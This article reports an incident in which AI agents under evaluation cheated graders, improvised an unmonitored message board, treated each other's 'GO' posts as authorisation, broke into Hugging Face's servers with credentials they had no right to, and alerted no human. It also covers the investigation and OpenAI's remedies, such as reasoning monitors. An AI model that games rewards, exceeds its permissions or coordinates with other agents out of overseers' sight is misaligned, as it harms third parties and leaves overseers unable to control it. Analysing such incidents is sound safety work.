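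Training had rewarded cheating too. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying machine to change the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common over the training runs that led to the research model.

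Mowshowitz points out in *What Happened* that OpenAI gave its models no way to earn a reward by reporting that a task was broken. If stopping earns nothing, even a 1% chance of cheating successfully is worth taking, unless the agent gives some weight to the harm it may do.

Collaboration was the third factor. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and training reinforced this as well. On 12 May, for instance, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. More agents began leaving notes, and the research model was in training while this earlier board of notes existed. OpenAI erased the board in early July when it rebuilt the service after an outage, but the agents had a new one within days.

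The board gave agents with different tasks a common goal of finding a general way to satisfy the grader. They were not rivals, so no agent lost anything if another passed. In Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation, by contrast, agents gained by getting their rivals removed.

### A limit the agents recognised

ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task, and many agents acknowledged that it was out of scope. One wrote that hacking outside infrastructure went beyond what the task allowed, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

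Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, more than 90% joined in, but some agents held back. A few read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. One obtained the power to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it, but kept using credentials it had no right to. OpenAI also found agents that acted to stop the transfer of private data.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others noted that they had no user to tell and didn't look for another way to report. An agent that saw a secret key exposed in some logs urgently called for containment, but it posted the call to the message board.

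The agents were not rivals, so they had no selfish reason to report one another, and an agent that did so could only have lost collaborators. OpenAI's written rules let an agent warn its user but not act as an enforcer, which offered little guidance to an agent that had no user.

The agents were stricter about sending an e-mail. One of them had gained access to an e-mail account and considered using it to politely ask a researcher for access to a private dataset. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan for that reason, and the first one dropped it.

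The veto came from an agent using the handle 38148C. Apart from the capital letter, this is the handle of the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into its servers. If it was the same agent, it was willing to attack the host of a person's data but objected to sending that person a polite request.

The procedure may explain part of the contrast. The agent with the e-mail plan asked before it acted, and one objection was enough to stop it. Nobody put the attack itself to a vote, and an agent that objected could only leave, while hundreds of others carried on. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of objecting to a plan. If 20 agents read a request for consent and decide independently, at least one will object 88% of the time. If the same agents simply choose whether to join, about 18 of them will. (Copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently, so the real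 chance of an objection would be lower.)

The plan was also easy to recognise as misconduct, and the agents lost little by giving it up, since they had other ways to look for the data. The episode shows that agents in this group could respect an ethical limit, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have respected one that conflicted with their main objective.

### Assignments, holds and a "GO"

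About ten hours after PHASEONE10841's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent became the board's chief coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of the work.

The result was only partly the "sprawling hierarchy" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes. The coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Others chose their own projects, and different agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

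The agents also developed rules for sharing things. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, post HOLD to make others wait, or VETO a plan. These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only agent B was allowed to write to a shared file. When the file disappeared and B didn't respond, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked it. On another occasion, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none answered. But some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work.

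A greater danger was that agents treated one another's messages as permission. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning that its task didn't authorise harm to real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent continued and called the message "authorization". The second agent had no more authority than the first, and its message carried no authority under OpenAI's written rules.

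### Handles, teams and signatures

The agents had to tell one another apart to divide up the work, so each chose a handle, often based on its task. For example, 23619E and 23619B were apparently both working on task 23619. Agents called others on the same task "exact duplicates" and formed teams with them, because anything one learned would directly help the others.

The handles were tags, since anyone could post under any name. But no agent had much to gain by faking one, and the system kept working for more than four days. Wijk and colleagues could trace almost any message to its author and found that a handle usually belonged to a single agent.

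At around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent reported that it had confused two handles, posted in another agent's name and set off an action by mistake. A different agent raised the possibility of deliberate impersonation, since the board didn't check names.

The agents responded with digital signatures. At 07:33, an agent called CDA23 posted a public key under its handle. It then signed its important messages, and other agents checked the signatures. By 09:51, at least 19 handles had keys. The agents signed 429 messages that day, including 90 from CDA23. The investigators think CDA23, a leading coordinator by then, wanted agents to be able to prove who they were when they told others to hold, go ahead or stop.

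A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of the key posted under that name. Agents could then rely on CDA23 in the afternoon being the same agent as CDA23 in the morning, but not on it being the agent that had used the name the day before, because nothing tied the new key to the older messages. An impostor that posted a key under another agent's name before that agent did would have passed every later check.

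A signature also could not make an order legitimate. When a mill receives a signed flour order with a token, it can trace the authority to spend £400 back to a baker. On the message board, an order could be traced only to the agent that had created the key, and no person had approved anything. If CDA23 had signed the GO message with the six-minute deadline, the recipient would have known who sent it but would still have had no permission to attack Hugging Face.

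A lasting name lets agents build up a record, which can be evidence of trustworthiness. But on this board, an agent earned a good record by helping the group cheat and break into other companies' systems, so an agent the group could rely on was a foe to both Hugging Face and OpenAI.

Some agents were also careless about checking signatures, and an unchecked signature gives no more protection than a handle. One agent considered verifying a message's signature, but decided that the message looked as if it came from the right agent and acted on it without checking. It then reported that it had followed "SIGNED" authorisation.

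The signatures came too late to affect the attack much, since Hugging Face shut the agents out the same day. They matter because a group of agents noticed a weakness in how they recognised one another and largely fixed it within hours, without human involvement. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice.

### Giving up a score for the group

Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for others. Agent 53927 agreed to try to force its machine to reset. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Agent 49903 proposed that agents leave behind a script that would post details about the grader after they submitted their answers. An agent stops running when it submits, so it could never use the information its own script collected, and it might fail its task if the script malfunctioned.

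The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents that were nearly out of budget or had already seen their computed flag. The agents called those that had seen their flag "poisoned", because they expected the grader to notice where the flag first appeared and disqualify them. One poisoned agent had a very large budget left and hesitated to give it up. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to an experiment and accepted the condition of "permadeath", meaning a failure it couldn't undo.

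In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to saying that agents "sacrificed themselves" and would prefer the dry style of an accident report. The objection is fair, because such words imply a motive. The agents gave up a chance of a passing score, and at least four explanations could account for that.

The agents may have valued other agents' success for its own sake. According to the investigators' paraphrases, some agents reasoned that helping the others would be altruistic. Agents routinely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. The investigators saw very little explicit trading of favours and no clear free-riding.

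**Shared interest.** Almost every agent wanted a way past the grader, so helping the group was often the best way to help itself. This probably explains most of the cooperation. It fits the table of motives, where 97 agents in 100 wanted information about the grader and only 21 mentioned helping others. It can't explain why an agent would help with an experiment whose result will arrive after the agent has stopped running.

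An agent that expects to fail loses little by running an experiment that ruins its own chances but helps other agents. Suppose an agent has a probability *v* of passing, and the experiment would raise the pass rate of each of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points, adding 0.3 passes on average. If the agent gives each of the others' passes a weight of *a* relative to its own, it should volunteer when 0.3*a* is greater than *v*. With a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another agent's success more than its own, with an *a* above 1.67. If it puts its chances at 1%, *a* only has to be above 0.033.

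A poisoned agent's consent is therefore weak evidence that it cared much about the others. The agents often misjudged what they were giving up. A poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already seen, so some gave up a near-certain success that they believed was worthless.

**Habits from cooperative training.** Agents may have learned to give up their own attempts to help others because their training rewarded it. Imagine five agents that each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, so that they solve 0.5 on average. If one abandons its own attempt and its findings raise the other four agents' chances to 20%, the average rises to 0.8. An agent rewarded for the group's total would gain from this, but one rewarded only for its own result would lose. Agents trained on the group's total could keep making this sacrifice in a test where the reward isn't shared. OpenAI confirms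 that it trained the research model to collaborate and believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of such training, but it hasn't described how it divided the rewards.

A simpler version of this last explanation is that an agent trained to carry out assignments from a coordinator might accept a harmful one without weighing the benefit to anyone. One agent that had promised to run an experiment reasoned along these lines, writing that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and "We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay the experiment by two hours, another agent pressed it to go ahead because the result would save hundreds of others. It appears to have given in, citing fairness and the value of the information. But obedience doesn't explain why the first agents left scripts behind, since they volunteered before the coordinator took any interest. It also doesn't explain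 why 49903, when its turn came to submit, estimated the risk, decided the benefit was too small and deleted its script.

The explanations can be combined. Shared interest made the board worth joining, and the recruiters seem to have approached agents with low expected scores. Training probably explains why agents so quickly treated strangers as teammates. Some concern for peers may also be needed, since an agent with nothing to lose still needs a reason to help. A small amount would be enough, and a trained habit could take its place.

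An experiment could separate these motives by changing one at a time, as Perrault and Wilder did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate include slightly over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. Their counts of the agents that took part are therefore probably close to complete.

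The investigators' account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and its summaries tended to reflect the viewpoint of whichever agent they described. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators found no case of it misleading them on purpose, but they couldn't rule it out.

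OpenAI set the investigation's period and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the explanation's claims about rewarded cheating and collaboration rest on OpenAI's own analysis. The company could redact material, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Other passages are paraphrased, and the investigators weren't sure they had understood some of them.

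Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they knew while editing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they say they stand by their conclusions.

### OpenAI's diagnosis and remedies

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. It also blames missing safeguards. The evaluation ran without the instructions and filters OpenAI uses in its products, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. Haldar goes further and sees the incident as more of a systems problem than an alignment problem.

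OpenAI's later tests give this view some support. Running the models with the instructions and software of its public products, without changing the models themselves, reduced their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But if that reduction had applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would still have attacked, and OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents at a time. At that scale the agents' dispositions still matter, because a single agent can start a message board that others join.

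In the first change to training, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose solving a task earns 1 and correctly reporting that it is impossible earns 0.5. An agent that is 90% sure its task is impossible then expects to earn 0.45 by reporting it. Reporting has a higher expected reward than cheating unless the agent thinks cheating has at least a 45% chance of success.

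If the reward for reporting a broken task is too large, an agent may give up on a task it could have solved. For example, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard task and a 50% suspicion that it is broken would expect a reward of 0.25 for reporting it and 0.2 for trying to solve it. The grader also has to identify which tasks are really broken, and ExploitGym's developers hadn't managed to remove theirs.

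The second change concerns trust between agents. OpenAI concluded that its agents weren't careful enough about whom they worked with, and it is building training environments that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Related training is meant to keep agents to their original task and permissions over long periods, even after they find exposed credentials or meet persuasive peers.

This addresses the GO message directly. The risk is that agents will also reject legitimate orders, since OpenAI sells systems in which one agent directs others. OpenAI's technical report describes making agents robust to manipulation over "non-verified channels", which suggests that OpenAI wants trust to depend on where a message comes from. A signature from an unknown agent wouldn't make a channel verified in this sense unless someone with authority had issued the key.

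OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at Sol's level or above use tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Alerts help only if people act on them. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff investigated another alert and traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, but the staff member on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. Under the new procedure, people responding to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
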